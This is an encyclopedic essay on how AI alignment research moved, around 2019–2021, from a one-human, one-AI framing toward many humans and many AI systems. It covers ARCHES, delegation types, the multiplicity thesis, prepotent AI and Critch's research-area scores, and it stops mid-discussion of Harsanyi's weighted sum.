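# The turn to many humans and many AI systems in thinking about AI risk, 2019–2021

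## One human and one AI system: how alignment was framed before 2019

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to behave in line with the wishes or values of a person, an institution or humanity at large. A research field formed around the problem in the 2010s, at a few universities, nonprofits and AI companies. For most of that decade, the field's technical papers were about whether one AI system would do what one human wanted.

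Between 2019 and 2021 several researchers argued that considering one human and one AI system was not enough. In their view, powerful AI would arrive in a world where many people and institutions hand over work to many systems, and those systems would bargain, compete and get in each other's way. These interactions could cause great harm even if each system did roughly what its owner asked. Several earlier researchers had stated in print what they were leaving out, and their reasons looked good at the time.

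### Terms

Some of the language comes from economics. A *principal* is a person or institution on whose behalf someone else acts, and the *agent* is whoever does the acting. An employer is a principal and an employee is an agent. The trouble between them, which economists call the principal–agent problem, is that the employee has desires of their own and knows things the employer does not. In alignment the AI system takes the employee's place. (Computer scientists also use "agent" for any program that perceives and acts, so the word does double duty in this literature.)

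Researchers have meant different things by "aligned". In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) applied it to a smarter-than-human system "that reliably pursues beneficial goals". Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed a narrower definition in a 2018 essay, in which a system A is aligned with an operator H if A is trying to do what H wants. This is now usually called *intent alignment*. It concerns what the system is trying to do, not how competent it is, so a system that misreads a shopping list and buys the wrong fruit can still be intent-aligned. Christiano's definition involves only one system and one operator.

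The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an *existential risk* as one that threatens human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some authors use the term only for extinction. *Existential safety* means preventing AI from causing human extinction or harm of comparable moral weight.

Bostrom also introduced the term *singleton* for a single decision-making power with effective control of the world, which could be a world government, a dictator or an AI system. A future with one dominant AI-enabled power is *unipolar*, and one with several is *multipolar*. Which is more likely depends partly on the speed of the *take-off*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a take-off fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. Later writers often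 call a take-off slow even if it lasts only a few years, provided the rest of the world has time to react.

### Five research agendas

The best guide to the older framing is *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by two of its critics, Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020). They compared their own work with five technical agendas published since 2014 and judged that four did not directly address AI systems serving several stakeholders. This was partly self-criticism, since Critch, a mathematician at UC Berkeley, had co-written one of the four, and Krueger, a machine learning researcher in Montreal, had co-written another.

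*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, was explicitly limited to "aligning a single agent to a single user". It proposed that a user give feedback on a system's behavior, that a "reward model" learn from the feedback to score outcomes, and that an agent learn by trial and error to earn high scores. Three questions were left out of scope "despite their obvious importance": whose preferences the agent should follow, how to trade off the preferences of different users, and when the agent should disobey. Leike, Krueger and colleagues thought the method would work whatever the answers were, though the answers might affect how much feedback it needed.

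The paper by Leike and colleagues does include more than one AI system. Some tasks are too hard for a person to judge unaided, so the user first trains a simpler agent and has it help evaluate the next one. For example, a user training an agent to write fantasy novels would use helper agents to summarize the plot and check the grammar. Leike and colleagues compared the arrangement to a company in which the user gives instructions at every level. Because every agent works for the same person, they discussed the danger that one agent's mistakes might grow larger in the next, but did not consider rival principals.

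Soares and Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, which released their agenda on December 23, 2014, with a post titled *Our new technical research agenda overview*. They described a group of "operators" giving goals to a single superintelligent system, smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and set other cases aside in a footnote. They noted many philosophical concerns about whether the system should learn the preferences of its operators, all humans, or all sapient creatures, but said the problem of getting a machine to learn values needs a solution regardless. Other agents appear in their paper mostly as a puzzle about reasoning. They imagined an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect. Since the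 copy must make the same choice, they asked what the agent should think would happen if it cooperated. This is a good question about how one agent should decide, but it leaves out what the two players' owners might want from each other.

Critch's earlier paper with Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), framed the problem in much the same way. It was about how to keep a system's behavior "aligned with the interests of the operators". In its opening example, a team of researchers whose members never disagree wants a plan for curing Parkinson's disease and would disapprove of one that wrecks the biosphere.

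*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a designer and a fictional robot that cleans an office. Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported work on privacy, fairness, economics and policy, but they focused on accidents, in which a designer had a task in mind and the system did something harmful instead. Their example still involves other people, since the robot should treat a stray cellphone, which might belong to someone, differently from a stray candy wrapper. A short passage on "multi-agent approaches" describes the ideal as understanding all the other agents, including humans, and not harming their interests, but the first technique it offers for achieving this is a model with one human.

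The fifth agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016, first published in *AI Magazine* in 2015), is the exception. It set out the priorities behind an open letter that drew more than 8,000 signatures. It covered unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, accidental wars between autonomous weapons, and networked systems that must decide how far to trust one another. Critch and Krueger granted that the part on law and ethics bears on systems with several stakeholders. But Russell and colleagues summed up their goal as AI systems that do "what we want them to do", and did not say what happens when "we" want different things. Most of their questions about conflicting parties fall under economics and law, while the computer science is largely about formally verifying, securing and correcting the behavior of a given system.

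### The formal version: cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The framing also had a mathematical form. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) started from inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique in which a program watches someone act and infers what they want. They saw two flaws in using it for alignment. First, a robot that watches a person make coffee every morning may learn to want coffee itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. Second, the technique assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, but silently making a cup as fast as possible is a poor way to teach anyone how the coffee machine works.

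"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game with two players, a human **H** and a robot **R**. At each step, both see the state of the world *s* and choose actions *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ. The next state depends on the current state and both actions. Both players receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), where θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start. The robot starts with only a probability distribution over possible values of θ and must learn more about it from what the human does.

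A toy example from the paper shows how this works. The human wants paperclips and staples. The weight she gives to paperclips is θ, a number between 0 and 1, so *p* paperclips and *q* staples are worth θ*p* + (1 − θ)*q* to her. She moves first and can make two items. The robot watches, then moves once, and can make either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she were acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would take two staples as a sign that she prefers staples and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own move but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint plan she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas someone acting alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

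So the human teaches and the robot learns, though the rules don't explicitly require either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea in simulation, on a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences. The robot estimated the reward better from demonstrations meant to teach than from demonstrations aimed only at getting the highest reward.

Because the players share a reward and θ is the only private information, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of plans reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see θ. This is far easier than the general case, in which each partner knows something the other does not. The proof assumes that the players can coordinate perfectly beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called infeasible in reality. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement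 Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later cut the computation by a further exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is rational, but kept the setting of one human and one robot.

With a second human who cares only about staples, the robot no longer has a single θ to discover. Someone has to decide how much weight to give each person's preferences, and each person has a reason to exaggerate their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw this problem and suggested that it would be interesting to have a robot maximize the collective utility of a group with competing objectives. They likened the task to mechanism design (the branch of economics that writes rules for people with private interests) and left it for future work.

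They also wrote that human employees have their own desires, whereas in AI the misalignment comes entirely from the principal knowing something the agent does not. With the correct reward function, they argued, one could simply program it in. This claim shows how far the framing had moved from economics, and it looks too optimistic even for one human and one robot. Leike and colleagues pointed out that an agent trained on the correct reward may still behave as if it had a different one, for instance because it explored too little during training.

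### Why the simplification seemed reasonable

The simplest reason for framing alignment around one human and one AI system was that even this case was unsolved. Critch and Krueger acknowledged that getting an AI system to do what one person wants was still hard in many domains. They also saw why a researcher worried about extinction might never feel the need to consider more than one person. An AI system that wiped out humanity would have failed to do what practically any human wanted, so imagining one human is enough to identify the failure.

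A related argument is that the problem of serving one person comes first, because a method for serving many people presumably has to include a method for finding out what any one of them wants. Soares and Fallenstein's footnote relies on this argument, as does the claim by Leike and colleagues that their approach does not depend on whose preferences go in. I find it persuasive as a reason to start with one person but much weaker as a reason to stop there, because it leaves open whether many well-aligned systems, each serving someone different, would together produce a safe world.

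The other reason was a forecast that AI might improve itself very quickly. If a system became good enough at AI research to do this in days, a project only a few months ahead of its rivals would end up far ahead of them, perhaps far enough to have what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to dominate the world. It could then form a singleton. Interactions between powerful AI systems would hardly matter, because only one system would count, and disagreements between humans would come down to what that system should value. Soares and Fallenstein reasoned along these lines. They thought people would probably build a generally intelligent system that would go on to create or become a superintelligent one, so the outcome would depend heavily on how well the first system reasoned.

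The forecast cannot explain all five agendas, though. Russell and colleagues quoted an expert panel of 2008–09 that was skeptical overall about an "intelligence explosion" but still recommended research on it. Amodei and colleagues wrote that nobody needs extreme scenarios to discuss accidents productively. In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch said that the paper by Amodei and colleagues reads perfectly well to someone who thinks existential risk is ridiculous, which he offered as a sign of its broad appeal. Both groups probably chose to consider one designer and one system less because of the forecast than out of machine learning habit, since an experiment in that field normally has one objective and one training run. The forecast mattered most to those who feared superintelligence, and for them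 a slower take-off would remove much of the case for thinking about a single system.

### Early exceptions

A few authors had already considered more than one human or more than one AI system. The earliest well-known proposal involved many humans and one system. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that became MIRI, proposed that a superintelligent system should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", wherever those improved wishes agree. One of his aims was to give people less reason to fight over building the first powerful AI, since it would serve everyone no matter who built it. Yudkowsky gave no procedure for computing the extrapolated wishes, and the proposal offers little guidance where they still conflict. It also assumes that one system will be in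 a position to carry them out.

"Racing to the Precipice", by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams of people racing to build the first powerful AI. It appeared as an Oxford report in 2013 and in a journal in 2016. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

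When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the other team can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. This is worth doing if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, or equivalently if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. So Δ/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the other team a reason to undercut it. With a lead of 0.3 and total enmity (*e* = 1), the chance of disaster is at least 70%. With half the enmity, the chance can fall to 40%, and at *e* = 0.3 the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

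Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that having more teams, or more enmity between them, can raise the danger. More surprisingly, the risk can also grow as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The model shows how competition between humans can make AI unsafe. It does not cover competition between AI systems, because the game ends when the first one is built, and the teams in it cannot negotiate.

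Bostrom went further in the chapter of *Superintelligence* on multipolar scenarios, in which several powers remain after the transition. He compared human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. Digital workers would be even harder to compete with, since their owners could copy them until wages fell to the cost of running one more copy. He worried that competition might even favor minds with no conscious experience, producing a hugely rich economy with nobody there to enjoy it. He also doubted that a multipolar world would last, because a later jump in technology or a treaty might still produce a singleton. The chapter is mostly economics and speculation. In discussing how to control an AI and give it values, Bostrom returned to one project and one system, and the book offers no technical research program on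 how systems with different owners might reach and keep a bargain.

The economist Robin Hanson gave the most detailed picture of a world with many artificial minds in *The Age of Em* (2016). He imagined that engineers learn to scan human brains and run them as software before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. These emulations, or "ems", are mostly copies of a few unusually productive people. They work for wages near subsistence in an economy that doubles in size about every month, while biological humans live off their investments. Hanson could apply standard economics and social science to the ems' cities, firms and families because ems have human motives, but this also means the book has little to offer on systems whose goals come from training. It is also uncertain whether the biological humans would keep their property for long, and Hanson expected the whole era to last perhaps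 a year or two by the calendar. Critch and Krueger cited the book in connection with whether humanity would count as extinct if emulations survived but no biological humans did, a question they chose not to answer.

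## Counting the humans and the systems: delegation and the multiplicity thesis

Yudkowsky's proposal involved all of humanity and one system, the racing model had several teams and one winner, and Hanson's book described an economy of emulated minds. These authors had no shared vocabulary to describe how their cases differed from one another, or from the usual case of one human and one AI system. Critch and Krueger supplied one in ARCHES, which Critch's research center announced on May 30, 2020. They classified situations by the number of humans first and the number of AI systems second.

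Critch and Krueger counted the parties to *delegation*, in which people who want something done hand responsibility for it to one or more AI systems. They preferred this word to "alignment", which is hard to apply beyond one person and one system. If ten people who disagree share a system, it is unclear what the system would have to do to be aligned with them. If one person uses ten systems, "aligned" might mean that each system does what the person wants, or that the ten together do. Talking about delegation also keeps the responsibility on the humans, without having to settle whether software has beliefs or goals.

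### The four types of delegation

In *single/single* delegation, one person hands a task to one system, as when someone asks a chatbot to draft a letter. A farmer who runs a fleet of harvesting robots is an example of *single/multi* delegation, and housemates who share a smart thermostat and disagree about the temperature are an example of *multi/single*. A road full of self-driving cars is *multi/multi*. Critch and Krueger observed that when two such cars meet, there are at least four parties (the two cars and their two passengers), and each car has to protect its own passenger while respecting the other vehicle.

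Critch and Krueger asked about three human abilities for each type of delegation. *Comprehension* is understanding how an AI system works and what it will do. *Instruction* is conveying to the system what it should do. *Control* is keeping or regaining hold of a situation when comprehension and instruction fail. They compared single/single delegation to a CEO, Alice, delegating to an employee, Bob. Alice needs a rough idea of how Bob works, and she has to explain her wishes in a way he will understand. If he starts to behave erratically, she needs to be able to revoke his building access or fire him. They treated shutting down a machine, which could be called an instruction, as a special case because it overrides all other instructions.

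Having more people and more systems creates new problems for all three abilities, most clearly for control. Shutting down a thousand systems at once may be dangerous even if shutting down one is safe, just as a hospital can cope when one doctor is out sick but not when all of them are. A partial shutdown can be even worse, because the systems still running may depend on the ones that stopped, as a pilot taking off depends on air traffic controllers. When several people oversee one system, they must also agree on who may switch it off. Requiring everyone's consent may leave a dangerous system running, while letting any overseer act alone allows a malicious one to threaten to cut off something the public depends on.

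### Hard cases: a company and a thousand copies

Critch and Krueger count an institution as a single stakeholder if it is organized and united enough for an AI system to model it as one human. They leave open when this is true. A small firm with one owner easily qualifies. A large company may qualify for some tasks but not others, since a board that agrees on scheduling software may split over whether to sell the company's AI to an army. The number of stakeholders therefore depends on the task, and it can change even when the people involved stay the same.

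The other hard case is a thousand copies of one model. Critch and Krueger's test is *operational separation*, which counts units as separate systems if they run on physically or virtually separate hardware, with fast connections inside each unit and relatively slow ones between units. By this test, a thousand copies that each talk to a different customer and rarely exchange messages are a thousand systems, even though their code is identical. A thousand processors working closely together on one answer are a single system. Separation is a matter of degree, and Critch and Krueger state no threshold. They accepted that either way of counting may be useful, but warned against treating a whole fleet as one agent by default, because this hides the work of dividing up tasks and deciding how much freedom each unit should have.

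Copies tend to make the same decisions, an important fact that a count based on operational separation leaves out. If one has a flaw, they all have it. Critch and Krueger suggested elsewhere in ARCHES that an AI system should perhaps take into account that it may be one of many copies. They compared it to a voter who thinks of staying home because his candidate will win anyway, and then wonders how many other supporters are thinking the same. So a thousand copies count as many systems in working out how they affect one another, but as something closer to one system in estimating how likely they are to fail.

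### The multiplicity thesis

The counting would matter little if powerful AI stayed in the hands of one person using one system. Critch and Krueger argued that it would probably not stay there for long. Suppose that somebody has worked out how one stakeholder can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system. They described four ways in which the situation could then change:

- Outsiders seek a share of control. Because the system could have a large effect on the world, other people and institutions have a strong motive to own it or to have a say in it.
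- The creators disagree. They may never have settled how to use the system, perhaps because they were not confident of success or did not know what it would be able to do. As the stakes rise, a team that used to act as one stakeholder can splinter.
- The creators sell copies, because there is money in it.
- Rivals replicate the system. Once other research groups see what is possible, they have intellectual and economic reasons to build their own.

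The *multiplicity thesis* is that soon after one stakeholder can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will likely be incentives for others to share control of it, for its creators or other institutions to replicate it, or both. Sharing control adds humans and replication adds systems, so together they lead from single/single delegation (one human, one system) to multi/multi delegation (many of each).

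The thesis is about incentives, which makes it hard to deny but weaker than it first sounds. Someone who expects a very fast take-off could accept nearly all of it. Rivals would badly want to copy the first superintelligent system but would have no time to do so, and outsiders would want a share of control but have no way to get one. The creators could make money by selling copies, but they might prefer to keep a decisive advantage. Disagreement among the creators could still arise, because it is the only part of the thesis that doesn't require outsiders. The thesis leads to a world with many powerful systems only if take-off is slow enough for people to act on their incentives.

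Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, a post of November 19, made the stronger prediction that powerful AI would spread fairly widely. He expected developers to face economic, social and political pressure to sell powerful AI that they could align with individuals. He acknowledged that he might be wrong and welcomed research on the case where one group keeps the technology, but he thought that case was less likely.

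The word "soon" in the thesis matters too. Critch and Krueger distinguished the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. Research on single/single delegation should help people understand the more complicated cases. But if a breakthrough in it leads several companies to release systems that each serve their own customers, the result is a multi/multi world whose designers studied only single/single delegation. Critch and Krueger concluded that people may need an understanding of multi/multi delegation "in short order" after the breakthrough. (Critch went on to argue that most alignment work does little for existential safety, which is a further claim and a much more disputed one.)

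### The case for preparing early

Even if many people will soon be using many powerful systems, the problem may not need to be studied now. Critch and Krueger described an optimistic view in which future people and institutions could coordinate their use of AI through laws, treaties and other non-technical means. Their main example was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which banned the production of CFCs only 14 years after scientists discovered that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. They also cited the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has no formal hierarchy and creates and governs internet protocols by "rough consensus and running code".

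On the pessimistic view, people would struggle to coordinate unless researchers had worked on technical solutions in advance. Critch and Krueger's closest precedent was the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, a sudden plunge in the stock market. They attributed it to the trading algorithms of competing stakeholders and warned that interactions between algorithms could do much more damage, and be harder to foresee, if AI let them act on a broader range of things. They also pointed to the First World War, when armies had machine guns and mustard gas but their tactics had not caught up.

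None of these precedents is conclusive. Internet protocols are a comparatively easy case, because nearly everyone gains by using the same standard, whereas an AI developer may gain by breaking an agreement that its rivals keep. The Montreal Protocol is a better example for the optimists, but it dealt with one family of chemicals, and 14 years could be a long time in AI. The flash crash did involve many owners and many automated systems, but the stock market survived it. The First World War is an example of leaders failing to understand new technology, but it offers little evidence about what happens when automated systems interact.

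Critch and Krueger added a thought experiment in which, ten years from now, half of all humans can think a thousand times faster than they do today. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly. But if the parts of the economy that sped up most were the polluting ones, they could quickly wreck the environment, and the upheaval might tempt many groups to seize power by destructive means. The example is useful because it contains no misaligned machine. The fast thinkers are ordinary people with ordinary goals, and each gets exactly the help they want from their own faster brain. Any disaster would come from their interaction and its speed.

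Critch and Krueger did not claim to know which view was right. Instead of a forecast, they offered a value judgement that, for the sake of existential safety and social stability, it is wise to think in technical detail about multi/multi delegation before the world becomes unstable and needs the answers. They noted that society usually learns from releasing a technology too early, but cannot learn from an error that causes extinction. This is a good argument for doing some work in advance, but it doesn't establish how much, and they said explicitly that they were not ranking their research directions.

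### Prepotent AI and disasters with no single culprit

Critch and Krueger introduced the term *prepotent AI* to describe the danger without assuming a single superintelligent agent. An AI system or technology is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if no group of humans could then stop or reverse the change, even if everyone suddenly agreed to try. Redirecting the change does not count as stopping it.

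Prepotence requires less than superintelligence, and Critch and Krueger named three narrower abilities that might be enough. One is doing science and engineering better than the world's top experts combined. Another is replicating too fast for people to intervene, much as a virus can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than it in any ordinary sense. The third is manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources. In its 2020 announcement of "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)", the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley described prepotence as more likely to come before superintelligence than after it.

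Critch and Krueger thought prepotent AI would kill people by default, though in principle it might not kill anyone. Humans need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, liquid water and digestible food, whereas machines already work under the ocean and on Mars. Humans could not survive in most possible future states of the Earth, so a technology that transforms the planet without great care for these conditions would probably violate one of them. Critch and Krueger call this the Human Fragility Argument. They admitted that nobody can say rigorously how much care would be enough.

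The definition covers a "technology" as well as a system, so a large collection of machines can be prepotent even if no single one is. Critch and Krueger listed five ways in which people might deploy AI that humanity cannot survive. In four of them, a single team built it. In the other, *uncoordinated development*, no one team is primarily responsible. In their example, Group A runs a powerful system for managing machine learning online, which is not prepotent because it lacks some key ability. Around the same time, Group B publishes an open-source algorithm that supplies the missing ability. Group A's system finds the algorithm, learns from it and becomes prepotent, and nobody has checked whether the combination is safe. Critch and Krueger likened this to carbon emissions, where each country follows its own economic interest and the harm comes from the total, and wrote that the world could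 accumulate "AI pollution" in this way.

To prevent this, they called for trusted assessments of which public algorithms and hardware could combine into something dangerous. This is a demanding proposal, because anyone who could reliably predict which parts would combine into prepotent AI would already know a good deal about how to build it, and publishing the prediction might help the wrong people.

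*Economic displacement* is one of four social conditions that Critch and Krueger thought would make such disasters more likely. Suppose that automated corporations outcompete human institutions in finance and manufacturing, and then in mining, oil drilling and forestry, until they can sustain and expand an economy without people. Humans would then have nothing to trade and no leverage over the corporations. If people could no longer stop this machine economy, it would be prepotent as a whole, even though no single person or institution had decided to deploy it. Its waste and resource use could make the Earth uninhabitable unless the leading corporations coordinated to provide for humans. Critch later developed a similar scenario into a story called the Production Web.

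*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, an October 2020 essay by a reader of ARCHES, made much the same point for a wider audience. In the essay's scenario, engineers make self-driving cars and most other AI products safe, but humanity still goes extinct from the side effects of many AI systems interacting.

The definition of prepotence has an awkward gap, however. Because of the clause about unanimous agreement, a machine economy that people could still switch off by acting together is not prepotent, even if they never do so because no country wants to go first. Yet that sort of failure is a natural worry when there are many stakeholders. Critch and Krueger noticed a related case, in which humanity keeps the ability to prevent its own extinction right to the end and fails to use it. They thought this case might be very important but set it aside.

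### How the 29 research directions divide

Most of ARCHES is a catalog of 29 research directions. Twelve are single/single and eight are single/multi, so 20 of the 29 have one human stakeholder. Another five are multi/single, and only four are multi/multi, involving many humans and many systems.

The four multi/multi directions are quite different from one another:

- *Capacity oversight criteria* would tell regulators how much computing power, data or other resources a group needs before it could build prepotent AI, and so when outsiders should inspect its work. A possible side effect is that developers would stop just short of the threshold, as drivers stay close to the speed limit.
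- *Social contract learning* would teach AI systems to respect the unwritten rules of a society as well as its laws. Self-driving cars offer early practice, since they have to avoid causing traffic jams together as well as crashes one at a time.
- *Reimplementation security* would stop one stakeholder from altering a system in a way that endangers everyone else.
- *Human-compatible equilibria* are economic and social roles in which nobody has much incentive to replace a person with a machine. Critch and Krueger illustrated the opposite with a business owner who outsources the layout of her blog to a search-optimization firm, then the headlines, and eventually all of the writing.

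The number is small partly because Critch and Krueger listed each research direction under the simplest case in which it is useful. Transparency, for example, appears under single/single delegation although it matters in all four types. Even the study of what happens when players in a game can inspect each other's reasoning is listed there. But the uneven count also reflects how little anyone knew. For the problem of controlling many systems that serve one person, Critch and Krueger identified difficulties but no research directions, and left the next steps to future researchers.

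### Critch's scores for ten research areas

In his November post, Critch assessed which research would help most, something ARCHES had not done. He scored ten existing research areas out of 10 and called the scores "entirely subjective". The scores cover how much new contributions to an area would help existential safety, how much a person who cares about existential safety would learn from the area, and how neglected it was in 2015 and 2020 and would be in 2030. He also added a "zero-human" category for research on AI systems that involves no human stakeholder.

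| Research area | Humans/systems | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
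| Side-effect minimization | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch gave only a 2 to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which researchers train several AI systems that act in a shared environment, even though he believed that most of the existential risk from AI over the coming decades and centuries comes from the complexity of multi-agent behavior. He gave the field a 6 for educational value because people who work in it see directly how hard it is to make such systems behave well. But he expected companies to use the results mainly to deploy fleets of fast machines. Even research on cooperation,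 which he considered the most promising part, might help machines cooperate with each other and leave humans out.

Critch gave a 7 to computational social choice, the study of algorithms for making group decisions, and an 8 to accountability research, which makes it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what AI systems do. He based his reasons on *governance demands*, his term for social and political pressure for AI technology to have or avoid some effect on society. A company can more easily dismiss a demand as impossible if the techniques for meeting it are ten years of research away than if they are one year away. Scientists who publish solutions early therefore make the demand look reasonable, and lawmakers can act on it. Critch thought this was the most important thing a computer scientist could do for existential safety. On accountability, he contrasted AI with medicine.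 Pharmaceutical companies need certification to develop synthetic viruses, must follow standard safety protocols and must undergo outside audits, while in 2020 virtually no public rules governed what a technology company developed in its own lab.

The scores follow the number of humans much more closely than the number of AI systems. Areas with no human stakeholder average 2 for helpfulness, those with one human average 4.75 and those with several average 7. The two areas with many AI systems got 2 and 8. Ten subjective scores are hardly enough for a statistical finding, but the pattern fits Critch's concern that understanding how AI systems interact is not enough and that researchers should also study how societies control AI. Interpretability is the clearest exception, as a single/single area with an 8. Critch valued it largely for a multi/multi reason, which was that institutions that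 rely heavily on AI may become opaque to one another and some transparency would help them cooperate.

### A million operations

The same post contains a short calculation about what large numbers do to safety. Critch asked readers to imagine that some AI-related operation happens a million times, which he called a modest number given the world's population, and that nobody wants it to cause a catastrophe even once. Let *p* be the probability that a single operation is safe. The probability that all of them are safe is *p* multiplied by itself a million times, so to be just 55% sure of avoiding catastrophe we need

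*p*^1,000,000 = 0.55, which gives *p* ≈ 0.9999994.

That is 99.99994% confidence in each operation, or about six failures in ten million. At a slightly lower 99.9999%, the chance that all million operations go well is only 37%. To be 99% sure of the whole million, we would need a failure rate of about one in a hundred million or lower.

Critch made a similar argument about harms that add up, such as pollution. If a million operations must together cause no more than 100 units of damage, each may cause at most 0.0001 units on average. Critch gave the limit as 0.00001 units, which is ten times too strict.

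The main calculation is exactly right if the operations succeed or fail independently. But a million runs of the same model in the same situation succeed or fail together, so 55% confidence in one run is also 55% confidence in all of them. Real deployments are somewhere in between, because copies of a model share their flaws but meet different users and circumstances. Using many copies can therefore lower the confidence required per operation, though a shared flaw will affect all the copies if it shows up.

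Testing can't easily provide this kind of confidence. A thousand safe trials are still consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of about 0.3%, which is about 5,000 times too high for Critch's target. This also assumes that conditions stay the same after the tests, whereas Critch worried about operations that are safe the first thousand times in a controlled setting and then continue as the world changes. He used the calculation to argue for agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they decide. He gave the area only 3 for helpfulness, because people can misuse its results, but 8 for educational value, the highest in the table.

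### What early readers objected to

Paul Christiano, whose definition of intent alignment was by then in wide use, questioned this argument in the comments on Critch's post. He pointed out that predicting whether a system will stay safe outside its test conditions is basically the goal of research on out-of-distribution robustness, the area with a score of 1.

The low score depends on the assumption that companies release a system as soon as it reaches some fixed level of reliability, so that better robustness research only brings the release date forward. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, in which case the research would make released systems more reliable. Critch replied that reliability dominates these decisions so strongly that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. Neither offered data. Critch's view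 that progress on alignment mostly speeds up deployment relies on much the same assumption.

Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, objected that Critch wrote as if demands for governance were generally good. He noted that established companies sometimes capture their regulators and use the rules to keep competitors out, and that most Americans would call at least one kind of regulation unjust, such as abortion law in conservative states or gun law in liberal ones. Critch had also praised the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as a step toward control of technology companies by "humanity". Filan argued that the law changed which people control them, and that one should ask whether the change is good. But he granted that making AI companies answer to more people would probably help with existential safety, because nearly everyone wants to survive. Critch answered that he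 valued the law because it started a process in which governments weigh in on what companies may design their systems to reason about, especially when they reason about humans. That explains his view of the GDPR, but Filan's broader point stands. The value of research that makes a demand easier to meet depends on how good the demand is, and Critch himself had asked researchers to focus on the demands that would reduce existential risk.

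Christiano was also struck by the large gap between computational social choice and multi-agent reinforcement learning, which he would have ranked the other way round, at least before thinking deeply about it. He agreed that many serious problems would remain even if researchers could align AI. But he thought the best responses were to improve institutions directly, which would mostly not look like AI research, and to make AI better at tasks that help guide society. He doubted that computer scientists were the best people for either. Sammy Martin, another commenter on Critch's post, replied that it was too early to say. He argued that if experiments with learning agents in social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma, revealed a new and damaging way for AI systems to coordinate, a specific regulation might fix the problem, but lawmakers would not have known to write it without the experiments.

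## One system serving several people

Critch had been working on multi/single delegation, in which several people delegate to one system, for three years before he scored these research areas. A couple who buy a household robot together face the same two problems as in the paperclips and staples example, since someone has to weigh their wishes against each other and each has a reason to exaggerate. They may also expect different results from the same action.

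Economists' minimum standard for such cases is *Pareto optimality*. A *policy* is a plan for what the robot will do in every situation, and it is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi supplied the classic recipe in 1955. Let *U*₁ and *U*₂ be the principals' utilities, numbers that measure how much each of them likes an outcome. By Harsanyi's theorem, every Pareto optimal policy maximizes the expected value of

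*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂

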